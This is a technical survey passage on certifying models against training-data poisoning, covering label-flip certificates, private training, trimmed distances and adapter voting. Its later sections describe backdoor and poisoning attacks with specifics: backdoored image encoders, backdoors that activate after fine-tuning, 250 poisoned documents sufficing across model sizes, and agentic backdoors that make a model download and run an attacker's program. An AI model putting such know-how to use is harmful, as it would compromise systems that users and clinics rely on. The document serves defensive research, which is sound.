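EnsembleCert needs the number of label flips that would change each head's answer. With squared loss and a linear head, the clinic can find this number by sorting coefficients, as described earlier. Kernel machines extend that approach to other models. A kernel Q measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel machine scores a new input with a weighted sum over the training examples, giving more weight to similar ones. As a neural network's layers get wider, its predictions after training approach those of a kernel machine whose kernel depends on the network's design.

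*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) certifies wide networks that behave like support vector machines, which are kernel machines that look for the widest gap between two classes. The attacker chooses labels, and the machine then trains on them. Sabanayagam and colleagues wrote the conditions for the trained solution as constraints, which turns the attack into a single mixed-integer program. The certificate is exact, but the method can handle only a few hundred labelled examples.

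Mohgaonkar and colleagues made this much faster by limiting how much weight any example can get. A support vector machine has a setting C that caps each example's weight. If C is small enough, every example reaches the cap whatever the labels are, and the prediction is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\, Q(x^*, x_i), \qquad y_i \in \{-1, 1\}$$

where x* is the test input. This is a weighted sum of the labels, so the clinic can find the exact radius by sorting, as it did for squared loss. Suppose six training photographs have similarities 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 to a test photograph, and the first four have the label 1. The score is 15 − 3 = 12. Flipping the most similar photograph lowers it to 2, and flipping the next lowers it to −6, so the certified radius is 1.

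With this method, a single model still had some certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set, while a vote among 1,000 heads can certify against at most 500. Across several datasets, a single model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than a vote among models of the same type, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues question whether splitting the data helps at all. But their evidence is about label flips. Voting can still certify predictions when the attacker can replace photographs, a case these exact certificates don't cover.

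For a network of finite width, the certificate is only approximate. The gap between the network and its kernel machine shrinks roughly as ln w/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer, and this bound holds only with high probability. A linear head avoids this problem because it is already a kernel machine, with the dot product of the features as its kernel. The CIFAR-10 network in these experiments had no nonlinear units, so its kernel was also essentially a dot product, and the results should carry over well to linear heads.

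### Random label flips

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) certifies linear heads by adding noise to the training labels. If we flipped each training label at random with probability q and then trained a head, its answer on a test photograph could depend on the flips. The smoothed classifier gives the answer that would come up most often over all random flips, and p is the probability of that answer.

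Suppose an attacker changes one label from 0 to 1. The noisy label was 1 with probability q and is now 1 with probability 1 − q. The KL divergence between these two distributions, which measures how different they are, is (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q). The flips are independent, so the divergence for n changed labels is n times as large.

To change the majority answer, the attacker has to bring its probability down from p to one half. Any change that does this has a divergence of at least ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))), so the prediction is safe if

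$$n\,(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q} \;<\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4p(1-p)}$$

With q = 0.1 and p = 0.999, the left side is 1.76 per changed label and the right side is 2.76, so the certificate covers one label. To cover ten, p must be within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 1. No clinic could train enough heads on random labels to confirm such a probability. A tighter calculation in the same paper certifies about twice as many flips for a given p.

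Rosenfeld and colleagues solved this by using least squares. On fixed features, the score is a weighted sum of the labels, Σ gᵢyᵢ, and the head answers 1 if the score is at least 1/2. A Chernoff bound, which limits how likely a sum of independent random terms is to stray far from its average, then gives the probability of the opposite answer:

$$P\Big(\sum_i g_i \tilde{y}_i \le \tfrac12\Big) \;\le\; \min_{t>0}\; e^{t/2} \prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t g_i \tilde{y}_i}\big]$$

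Here ỹᵢ is the noisy label. Each factor in the product has only two terms, so the calculation needs no random sampling.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried several sets of features:

| Task | Features | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 50 numbers from a network trained on the other eight digits | 94.5% accuracy, against 99.1% for an undefended network |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 numbers derived from self-supervised features | 50% certified accuracy at 175 flips |
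| Dogs and fish | A network pretrained on ImageNet without dogs or fish | 81.3% certified accuracy at 23 flips |

The dog and fish task is closest to the clinic's because its features came from a network pretrained on other pictures. Flipping the labels of 23 of the 1,800 training images was enough to change more than 99% of an undefended head's predictions.

It's unclear how much of this protection came from the noise. The certified model used q = 0.0001, so about 84% of random draws would flip none of the 1,800 labels. The majority answer therefore always matches that of the ordinary least-squares head. Sorting the coefficients gives that head's exact radius, which is at least as large as the one from label noise. The undefended head used a different loss, which could account for some of the difference.

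Rosenfeld and colleagues' certificate doesn't cover feature collisions, because its proof assumes fixed features and altering an image changes them. They nevertheless say that it covers clean-label attacks, reasoning that altering an image so that its features no longer match its label is equivalent to altering the label. Their derivation also treats the regularization strength as fixed, but they choose it partly from an estimate that uses the labels. A clinic should choose the strength using trusted data.

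### Differentially private training

Differential privacy is a limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of a computation. It also limits what a poisoned example can do. A randomized training procedure M has pure differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible results,

$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big)$$

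Let S be all the heads that call a given scan diseased. Suppose a head trained on the clinic's data gives its most likely answer with probability p_A and the next most likely with probability p_B. After n changes, the first is still at least e^(−nε) p_A and the second is at most e^(nε) p_B. The most likely answer therefore can't change if

$$2n\varepsilon < \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

With ε = 0.1, p_A = 0.95 and p_B = 0.05, the right side is 2.94, so the certificate covers 14 changes. With only two classes, the prediction holds as long as the wrong answer's probability stays below one half. This is guaranteed when nε < ln(0.5/0.05) = 2.30, which covers 23 changes. Each change can be a replaced example if the privacy definition lets D and D′ differ by one replacement. Some definitions allow only an added or deleted example, so a replacement counts as two changes.

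The clinic doesn't know p_A exactly, so it has to train many heads with fresh noise and count their predictions. If 1,000 heads all predict "disease", it can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, and the two-class rule certifies the prediction against 42 changes. More heads would raise the number of certified changes, and training them takes little compute because the features are stored.

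Ma and colleagues (2019) showed that any differentially private learner has some provable resistance to poisoning, according to *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Their result covers the weaker (ε, δ) version of privacy, which allows the limit to fail slightly. The usual way to train privately, which clips each example's gradient and adds random noise at every update, has only this weaker guarantee, and δ makes the limit on n changes worse than the simple rule above. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) stresses that the training itself has to be private, which requires tracking the privacy loss over every round. Adding noise only to test inputs does not make the training private.

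Freezing the backbone helps because the noise goes into every trained weight, and its total size grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. For the same clipping and noise level, the total noise is about 170 times smaller for the 770-parameter head than for the full 22-million-parameter backbone.

A simple head may not need the noise. Suppose the clinic trains a two-class logistic head, with features rescaled to length 1, until it reaches the minimum of the average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖². By a standard stability argument, replacing n of the N examples can move the weights by a distance of at most

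$$\frac{2n}{N\lambda}$$

The score on a test photograph can't move by more than this either. With N = 8,946 and λ = 0.1, a score of 0.2 (a 55% predicted chance of disease) is safe against 89 replaced photographs. The proof doesn't need intervals, voting or random sampling. But such a strong penalty also shrinks the scores, so the clinic would have to check how many photographs score high enough and how much accuracy it loses. The argument depends on the loss having a single minimum, so unlike private training, it doesn't work for a head with a hidden layer.

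Two 2026 papers apply this type of certificate to backdoor attacks. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* starts from differential privacy. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* uses $f$-divergences, a broad family of measures for comparing probability distributions that includes KL divergence.

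### Trimmed distances

When there are only a few examples per class, there isn't enough data to train many heads. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) instead measures the distance from an input's features to those of each example. For each class, it drops the t largest and t smallest distances and averages the rest, then predicts the class with the smallest average.

Suppose the five diseased examples are at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from a test scan, and t = 1. FCert drops the 1 and the 5, so the score is (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. An attacker who can replace one example raises the score the most by replacing the closest one with something far away. FCert then drops the 2 and the fake, and the score becomes (3 + 4 + 5)/3 = 4. Replacing the farthest example with something very close lowers the score to (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. With one poisoned example, the score therefore stays between 2 and 4.

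If the five healthy examples are at distances 6 to 10, their score is 8, and one poisoned example can lower it no further than 7. The disease score can rise no higher than 4, so the scan stays "disease" even if the attacker replaces one example in each class. With t = 2, each score is the median, and the attacker can replace two examples in each class without changing the result, because the disease score is at most 5 and the healthy score is at least 6. If the distance has no upper limit, more than t poisoned examples in a class break the certificate. The largest allowed t is just under half the class size.

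Wang and colleagues prove that the certificate is tight, meaning that one more poisoned example than the radius allows can change the prediction or produce a tie. The attacker can do this by copying images already in the set. The proof assumes that the number of examples in each class stays the same, which is reasonable if the user decides how many to collect.

The FCert experiments used frozen features from CLIP and DINOv2, public image models from OpenAI and Meta, on three image datasets. The standard test had five classes with five examples each, and 100 test images. Without poisoning, FCert was about as accurate as other few-shot methods. Its certified accuracy was higher than that of voting and nearest-neighbour certificates. It was also higher than the accuracy of ordinary linear heads when they were poisoned with one attack, an adapted feature collision. FCert took less than 8 milliseconds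 to prepare for each test input, compared with 112 for training a linear head and 284 for a vote among 1,000 classifiers. Tests on text with commercial feature services gave the same ranking.

Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, improved on FCert by using the class names. CLIP turns pictures and text into features, so their method, LeFCert, also measures how close the test image is to a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The user writes the phrase, so the attacker can't poison it. On one image dataset with three poisoned examples, LeFCert's certified accuracy was 92%, compared with 70% for FCert. The tests used ten random tasks with five test images each, so one image changes the accuracy by two percentage points.

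Lai and colleagues also address the bounded attacker, who is hard to certify against because intervals widen so quickly in a deep backbone. They average the backbone's features over many copies of the input with random noise of standard deviation σ. If every feature vector has length 1, an edit of length r (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) can move the averaged features by at most

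$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r}{\sigma}$$

This works for any backbone, however deep, without analysing its layers, but it is only useful for small edits. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 2 of the 255 brightness levels gives r ≈ 3. With σ = 0.25, the limit is then nearly 10, which is uninformative because two averaged feature vectors can never be more than 2 apart. The noise also lowers accuracy, so Lai and colleagues remove most of it with an image-cleaning model before computing the features. With this step, LeFCert certified 48% of images in a test with seven poisoned examples, where every other method certified none.

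### How the methods compare

| Method | Attacker | What makes a prediction safe | Work with stored features | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting across shards | Substitution | A lead of at least 2n + 1 votes | Hundreds or thousands of heads | The radius is at most half the number of shards |
| Voting with each head's own radius | Label-only | The cheapest set of vote changes takes more than n flips | A few heads, with an exact certificate for each | Doesn't cover altered photographs |
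| Exact kernel or least-squares certificate | Label-only | Flipping the n most influential labels doesn't change the answer | One head, and a sort for each test photograph | Only approximate for networks of finite width |
| Random label flips | Label-only | The majority answer under random flips is nearly certain | One small calculation for each test photograph | Needs a linear least-squares head |
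| Private training | Substitution | 2nε < ln(p_A/p_B) | Many heads trained with noise | Holds only with high confidence, and noise lowers accuracy |
| Strongly regularized head | Substitution | The score is larger than 2n/(Nλ) | One head | A strong penalty may lower accuracy |
| Trimmed distances | Substitution, with fixed class sizes | The highest possible distance for the predicted class is below the lowest for any other | Distances and a sort | Fewer than half of each class can be poisoned |

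## Certifying adapters in language models

LoRA adapters are a standard way to fine-tune language models, which write text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These adapters change the model's features, but sorting label coefficients, trimming distances and bounding a linear head all need features that stay the same throughout training. The published certificates for these adapters use voting, because intervals widen inside the adapter and again in every layer above it.

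### Two trained matrices in one layer

LoRA trains both matrices in the product BA, usually starting with B at zero and A at random values. The gradient for A is a product that includes B, so with this start the first update changes only B, and A still has an exact value. From the second update on, A's gradient depends on a B that is known only as a range, so A becomes a range too. The certifier then has to multiply two ranges, as in the earlier example with two trained weights.

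Suppose a rank-8 adapter with a scaling factor of 1 is applied to a 384 × 384 matrix, and the inputs are all 1 or −1. The entries of A and B are about 0.05 in size, with mixed signs, and each is uncertain by 0.001. If the certifier multiplies B by A before bringing in the inputs, each output is uncertain by about 0.31, because the calculation lets the same entry of B take a different value for every input. Multiplying the inputs by A and then the result by B reduces the uncertainty to about 0.16, because each entry of A and B is used only once per output.

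Training all 147,456 entries of the matrix directly, with the same uncertainty of 0.001 each, would give 0.38. The adapter trains 24 times fewer numbers, but its outputs are only about 2.3 times less uncertain.

### Every later layer widens the range

*Activation Boundary Matching* (2025) explains that a change in an adapter affects the model's output only through the layers that follow it. Even if the weights of those layers are frozen, their inputs are now uncertain, and an attention layer multiplies its inputs by each other. It scores each pair of tokens by multiplying a query vector by a key vector, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to mix a third set of vectors.

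Suppose the query and key vectors have 64 entries of size 1, each uncertain by 0.1. Their dot product is uncertain by 64 × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.01) = 13.4, or 1.7 after the usual division by √64. If two tokens have equal scores, each should get a weight of 50%, but with this much uncertainty, interval arithmetic allows anything from 3% to 97%. After one such layer, the bounds give almost no information about which token the model attends to, and a language model has many of these layers.

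Sosnin and colleagues wrote their rules for feed-forward networks, which only multiply by weight matrices and apply activation functions. They leave division out of their interval arithmetic because it causes trouble when the divisor's range includes zero, and these networks don't need it. A transformer also divides by an uncertain number when it normalizes its features, as does AdamW, a common optimizer for LoRA, when it updates the weights.

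Depth makes certification harder even without attention. In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) trained fully connected networks on more than five million credit-card records. To certify at least 95% of test predictions when up to 50 records could change, they needed batches of over a million records for a four-layer network.

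### What the certifier can still store

The layers below the first adapter behave like a frozen backbone. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (2026) states the condition that the model must compute the input to each adapted matrix before it applies any adapted matrix. The query, key and value adapters in a single attention layer meet this condition, so for any example the attacker hasn't altered, the certifier can store their inputs exactly and start the intervals from those values.

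This makes the last attention layer the easiest place to put a certifiable adapter, although the certifier has to store a vector for every token instead of one per example. If the clinic's backbone splits each photograph into 196 patches and adds one summary vector, the stored features grow from 14 megabytes to about 2.7 gigabytes, which is still manageable. The certifier needs interval rules only for that attention layer and its normalization, not for the whole network.

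No one seems to have published a parameter-interval certificate for LoRA by October 2026, at least among preprints, where most of this work first appears. The closest results certify heads. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (October 2026) trains classifiers to detect hate speech in tweets, using features from three recent language models with roughly one to two billion parameters. It uses Abstract Gradient Training to bound how much the head could change if someone replaced training examples. The paper uses these parameter intervals to bound the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data, but a poisoning certificate needs the same kind of intervals. Stronger gradient clipping gave tighter bounds.

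Wicker and colleagues also used the film-review set-up described earlier, with a small network on frozen GPT-2 features, and reached nearly 80% accuracy. They certified some test predictions against adding and removing up to 50 reviews in a batch of 20,000, and against about twice as many changes when reviews could only be removed.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) start from the existing model and search for a region of weights in which its performance on an earlier task provably stays above a chosen level. After any update, they move the new weights back into this region, so they don't need to follow the training run. The guarantee holds however much of the new data an attacker controls, up to a small probability of error from estimating performance on a finite sample. It covers only the earlier task, so an attacker could still corrupt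 what the model learns from the update.

### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker avoid the problem with partition voting, training one adapter per shard. The proof treats any adapter whose shard is poisoned as if the attacker controlled its vote, so it doesn't depend on how LoRA works internally. They count changes as Levine and Feizi do, so replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

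They seek two guarantees. *Stability*, described earlier, means that no allowed poisoning can change the answer. *Validity* means that no allowed poisoning can make the model produce a particular harmful output.

An attacker can change a language model's answer without making it harmful. Suppose someone asks how to clean a kitchen counter, and the model suggests bleach and water. If an attacker makes the answer start with "To" instead of "You", the answer is no longer stable but is still harmless, whereas an answer suggesting bleach and ammonia, which give off toxic gas when mixed, could get somebody hurt. Classifiers rarely need to distinguish changed answers from harmful ones because they have few possible answers. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, and many of them are harmless rewordings.

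In other cases small changes matter. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a chemistry procedure, where changing 2.3 grams to 2.2 could spoil the result, so the user would want stability.

### Moving votes to a harmful token

Ordinary voting certificates establish stability by measuring the gap between the winning token and the runner-up. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which finds the smallest number of adapters an attacker must control to make a chosen token win. The attacker's best strategy is to repeatedly move a vote from the current leader to the target token.

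Suppose 20 adapters vote on the next token of the cleaning advice:

| Votes moved | water | soap | vinegar | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

The attacker must change five votes to make "ammonia" win outright, or four if ties go to "ammonia". Changing the answer to "soap" takes only two, since moving two votes from "water" to "soap" makes it 8 to 7 for "soap". If ties go to "water", this token is certified stable against one change and certified valid against four. Making a harmful token win always changes the answer, so the validity certificate is at least as strong as the stability certificate when both use the same votes.

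TPA does this calculation in stages instead of one vote at a time. It first lowers the leader's vote count to match second place, then lowers both to match third, and so on. The formula printed in the paper appears to add the target's existing votes to the number the attacker must move. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their radii are somewhat too large wherever some adapters already voted for the harmful token.

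### Certificates for whole sequences

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a certificate for the fifth token holds only if the attacker cannot change any of the first four.

Ghitu and Wicker certify each token position in turn and keep the weakest result. If the certificates for four tokens cover 9, 8, 3 and 7 changes, the four tokens together are certified against 3. For validity, they give every adapter the beginning of the harmful phrase, have the adapters vote on its next token, and again keep the weakest result. This is stricter than necessary if the attacker needs the whole phrase, because the attacker would have to win the vote at every position. The strongest certificate would then also hold for the phrase.

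Voting token by token is slow because all the adapters must wait for each vote before continuing. Instead, each adapter can generate several tokens on its own and then vote on the whole phrase. The same proof works for phrases. But adapters may word the same meaning differently, which splits the vote and may weaken the certificate.

In a conversation, the attacker may need to succeed several times. If the user replies "Are you sure?", a poisoned model has to give the bad advice again for the attack to work. Ghitu and Wicker use a mixed-integer program to find which shards an attacker would poison to break as many prompts as possible with one budget. This gives a guaranteed number of surviving prompts but doesn't identify which ones survive. Someone who cares about a particular answer still needs the certificate for that answer.

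### Choosing tools with 500 adapters

Many language models now call outside tools, such as a program that sends a payment. Ghitu and Wicker tested whether poisoning could make a model call the wrong one. They split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. On each shard, they trained a rank-8 adapter for OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They counted every other valid tool call as harmful, so in effect the certificate shows that the model would still make the same call.

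| | Adapters in all 16 layers | Adapters in the last 3 layers | No adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tool | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Median certified radius | 249 | 163 | – |
| Radius as a share of the training data | 0.5% | 0.33% | – |

The radii count examples added to or deleted from the whole dataset, so a radius of 249 covers only 124 replacements. With 500 shards, the largest possible radius is about 250, so the adapters were nearly unanimous on at least half of the test calls.

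The adapters could still all be wrong. The median radius measures how hard a call is to change, while the 67% is the share of calls that were right. If both figures come from the same test calls, at least 17% of calls were both correct and certified to a radius of 249. The true share is probably higher, since adapters are more likely to agree when the task is easy, but the paper doesn't report certified accuracy.

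Training fewer layers made this certificate weaker, although it would make interval bounds tighter. A voting certificate assumes the attacker fully controls a poisoned adapter, whatever its size, so the certificate's strength depends only on how many adapters agree. Adapters limited to three layers had more trouble learning the task from 100 examples. If only two tools received votes, a radius of 163 would mean a split of about 413 to 87.

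Freezing had the opposite effect in Levine and Feizi's image experiments, where linear heads on shared features agreed far more often than networks trained from scratch. Small networks trained on 50 images had little chance of learning good features. OLMo already has good features, and adapting more of its layers helped it use them. For voting, the best amount to freeze is the amount that most helps models trained on very little data agree on the right answer, and finding it requires testing on the task itself.

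Adapting only the last three layers, rather than all 16, made answers up to 5.9 times faster. The adapters can share the 13 frozen layers, so one token should take 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513 layer computations instead of 500 × 16 = 8,000, which is 5.3 times fewer. Voting still takes a lot of computing. With all layers adapted, a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor that ran the adapters one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running all the adapters in parallel would bring this back to about 0.3 seconds, but would require enough hardware to run 500 models at once. Training and deploying the whole system took under two hours on a single processor.

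### Preference tuning with 20 adapters

Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. They used a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers and three models with one to four billion parameters. They split the data into 20 shards and trained a rank-64 adapter on each with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. For the harmful targets, they used the dataset's helpful but unsafe responses.

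These are the shares of test prompts whose first token they certified against nine added or deleted examples in the whole dataset:

| Model | Stable, plain voting | Stable, with run-offs | Valid, TPA | Valid, TPA with prompts certified together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

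The first token matters because an answer that starts with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" often goes on to comply with a harmful request. The run-off column is higher than the TPA column because run-offs use a different voting rule.

The certificates weaken quickly as the answer gets longer. With run-offs, the certified stable part averaged about 8 tokens when one example was changed and about one token when nine were changed. TPA could rule out the harmful response for 20 to 25 tokens with one change and for 8 or 9 with nine. This was a hard test for the method, because Ghitu and Wicker gave the model the start of the unsafe response and checked whether poisoning could make the model continue it.

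The last column needs checking. A poisoned adapter can misbehave on every prompt, so it is surprising that certifying prompts together raised Gemma's figure from 26.2% to 95.5%. For stability, certifying prompts together never added more than about nine points. The printed program for validity also lets the attacker use only the adapters that already vote for the harmful token, while the proof describes the reverse. If the code followed the printed version, it would miss most attacks and the figures would be far too high.

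Nine changes is close to the most that 20 adapters can cover. In the attack by Sun and colleagues, 10 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones were enough to change a model's answers. Covering 10 added examples takes at least 21 adapters that all agree, and each would have about 48 examples to learn from.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference tuning, but their comparison doesn't show how much the training method mattered. The supervised tool-calling experiment produced stronger certificates, but it also used 25 times as many shards and a different task.

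### Attacks larger than the certificate covers

To test voting against a real attack, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data. The poisoned examples trained the model to mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, whenever the prompt ended with "What do you think?" They measured how much more often this model mentioned the subject than one trained on clean data.

Voting reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are). The highest success rate against a single model was 48.9%, for OLMo on Tesla, and voting reduced it to 5.7%. For Qwen on immigration, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%. Gemma was harder to poison even without voting, and its highest rate fell from 13.3% to 1.1%.

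The certificate doesn't explain these results. With 10% of the data poisoned, almost every shard contains poisoned examples, and the proof allows an attacker with that many shards to produce any answer. The adapters in the vote may have resisted the poisoning partly because they learned less, since each of the 20 trained for 250 steps while the single model trained for 5,000. A single model trained for 250 steps would have helped test this.

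### What longer phrases do to the vote

In an appendix, Ghitu and Wicker repeated the preference experiment on OLMo and Gemma with votes on phrases of five tokens. The certificates for the first ten tokens were about as strong as before, but later phrases were much harder for an attacker to change. Ghitu and Wicker read the answers and found that the models tended to give a standard refusal or no answer, so the adapters' votes matched because they all produced the same boilerplate. They expect this to happen more with more shards, since each adapter then has less data. A user who saw only the certificate could mistake a model that refuses everything for a very secure one.

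Voting on phrases reduced the computation needed for validity certificates. To check a harmful response token by token, the researchers have to prompt every adapter again at each position, so 20 adapters and a 60-token response take 1,200 prompts. With five-token phrases, the same check takes 240, and the guarantees were similar. Phrase voting didn't reduce the computation for stability certificates, because each adapter writes its answer once and the researchers store it.

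## What the certificate leaves open about the pretrained model

All 500 of Ghitu and Wicker's adapters ran on the same copy of OLMo. If somebody had planted a fault in OLMo beforehand, every adapter could have inherited it, and all of them could have voted for the faulty answer, which would have given that answer the largest possible certified radius. Every certificate that takes the pretrained model as given has this problem.

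Let F(x; φ, D) be the clinic's answer on photograph x after it trains a head on dataset D with backbone φ. The prediction is certified stable when

$$\forall\, \tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D): \quad F(x;\, \varphi,\, \tilde{D}) = F(x;\, \varphi,\, D)$$

Only the dataset D̃ varies in this formula. The backbone φ is fixed, so the guarantee is that, given this backbone, no allowed change to the clinic's data can change the answer. The nominal model's answer on the right-hand side also depends on φ, so if φ is faulty, the equation can hold with the same wrong answer on both sides.

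The certifier could not account for a tampered backbone by letting φ vary too. The method of Sosnin and colleagues can start from a range of weights, but a range wide enough to include such a backbone would be far too wide to certify anything.

### A correct proof of a wrong answer

Suppose the clinic's backbone outputs two features, (0, 1) for every healthy eye and (1, 0) for every diseased one. The clinic trains a linear head on 100 photographs of each kind, labeled 1 for disease and 0 for healthy. Minimizing the squared loss gives weights of (1, 0). The head predicts disease when the score is above 0.5.

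Each weight is the average label of one group of photographs, so the certified radius against label flips is easy to find. If an attacker flips 50 of the healthy labels, the second weight rises to 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold. The 51st flip changes the answer for healthy eyes, so their radius is 50. For diseased eyes the radius is 49, because the 50th flip lowers the first weight to 0.5.

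Suppose somebody tampered with the backbone before the clinic downloaded it, so that any photograph with a small mark in the corner gets the features (0, 1). None of the clinic's training photographs has the mark, so the clinic stores the same features as before and trains the same head.

| Photograph | Clean backbone: answer | Clean backbone: radius | Tampered backbone: answer | Tampered backbone: radius |
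|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no mark | healthy | 50 | healthy | 50 |
| Diseased, no mark | disease | 49 | disease | 49 |
| Diseased, with mark | disease | 49 | healthy | 50 |

In the last row, the tampered model misses the disease, and the clinic can correctly prove that no attacker who flips up to 50 labels could change that result. The clinic couldn't detect the fault from certified accuracy on unmarked photographs, because that accuracy is 100% against 49 flips with both backbones. A vote among many heads would fail in the same way, because every head would receive the same false features.

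A backdoor certificate would do better here, within the limits described earlier. If the mark were among the triggers it covers, a sound method could not certify the unmarked photograph showing disease as "disease", because adding the mark changes the model's answer.

Even a pretrained model with no planted fault can be fragile to small edits at test time, so the clinic could certify a wrong answer on an edited photograph as stable.

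### Backbones that arrive with a backdoor

In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) built a backbone much like the tampered one in the example. They altered the weights of a clean image model so that pictures containing a small white square got nearly the same features as one chosen picture of a truck. Other pictures kept roughly their original features. Then they trained ordinary classifiers on the altered backbone with clean data.

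In the main test, a classifier built on the attacked backbone labeled 99.73% of pictures containing the square as trucks, compared with 10.38% for one built on the clean backbone. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 76.18% with the attacked backbone and 76.14% with the clean one. The attack also worked on public models from Google and OpenAI.

The attack depends on the new head recognizing the chosen picture as a truck, and the attacker doesn't control how the head is trained. Jia and colleagues tried three truck pictures separately, and the success rates were 99.73%, 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together gave a rate of 99.24%, so an attacker can hedge by using several pictures.

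Jia and colleagues consider attacks by a supplier who tampers with its own model and by a third party who downloads a clean model, alters it and publishes the altered copy. Both are forms of weight poisoning, because the attacker changes the weights directly. The clinic's training data can be clean, so the poisoning budget n does not account for these attacks.

Training the whole model can remove such a backdoor. According to *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), BadEncoder succeeded 99.8% of the time when only the classifier was trained on clean data. One pass of full fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 12.7%. With a different pair of datasets, training only the classifier reduced the rate to 0.2%. Jia and colleagues reported 98.51% for that pair, perhaps because their classifier recognized the chosen picture and the one in the 2022 paper didn't.

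Freezing the backbone makes the certificate practical, but it also preserves anything an attacker planted in it. Full fine-tuning may remove an old backdoor, but then poisoned fine-tuning data can affect every weight, which makes the bounds much looser.

Full fine-tuning no longer reliably protects against a backdoored pretrained model. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor that stays inactive in the released model and becomes active after the victim trains the whole model on clean data. Their attack succeeded up to 97% of the time. An older attack that relied on frozen layers fell from 99% success to 0% once every layer was trained.

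One of Jin and colleagues' tests is close to the clinic's case. The model learned to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals, and they tested it on images from a fourth. For about 72% of the tumour images, the model gave the correct answer without the trigger and "no tumour" with it. The attacker had to guess the victim's task and collect some similar data beforehand.

Whether a backdoor carries over may also depend on the task. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) took frozen parts from a poisoned speech model and reused them in an otherwise clean pipeline. A backdoor in emotion recognition survived the reuse better than one in speech transcription. The main carrier was the part that turned audio into features, which a clinic would be most likely to reuse.

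### Poisoned pretraining data

An honest supplier can also release a compromised backbone, because much pretraining data comes from the public web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much poison this takes. They pretrained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model write gibberish when its input contained a trigger.

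The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. This helps in choosing n, which the attacks on adapters described earlier could not settle. A clinic should think of n as a count rather than a share, and shouldn't assume collecting more clean photographs will force an attacker to supply more poisoned ones.

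A vote among separately pretrained models could certify against 250 added documents, but it would need at least 501 models that all agree. If 260 billion tokens were split among them, each model would get about 519 million, enough for only about 26 million parameters at the 20 tokens per parameter that Souly and colleagues used.

The 250-document figure applies to simple behaviours. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

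Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, with a much more dangerous planted behaviour: downloading and running a program chosen by the attacker. They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the data. They then trained the models to operate a computer through typed commands, using only clean data, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

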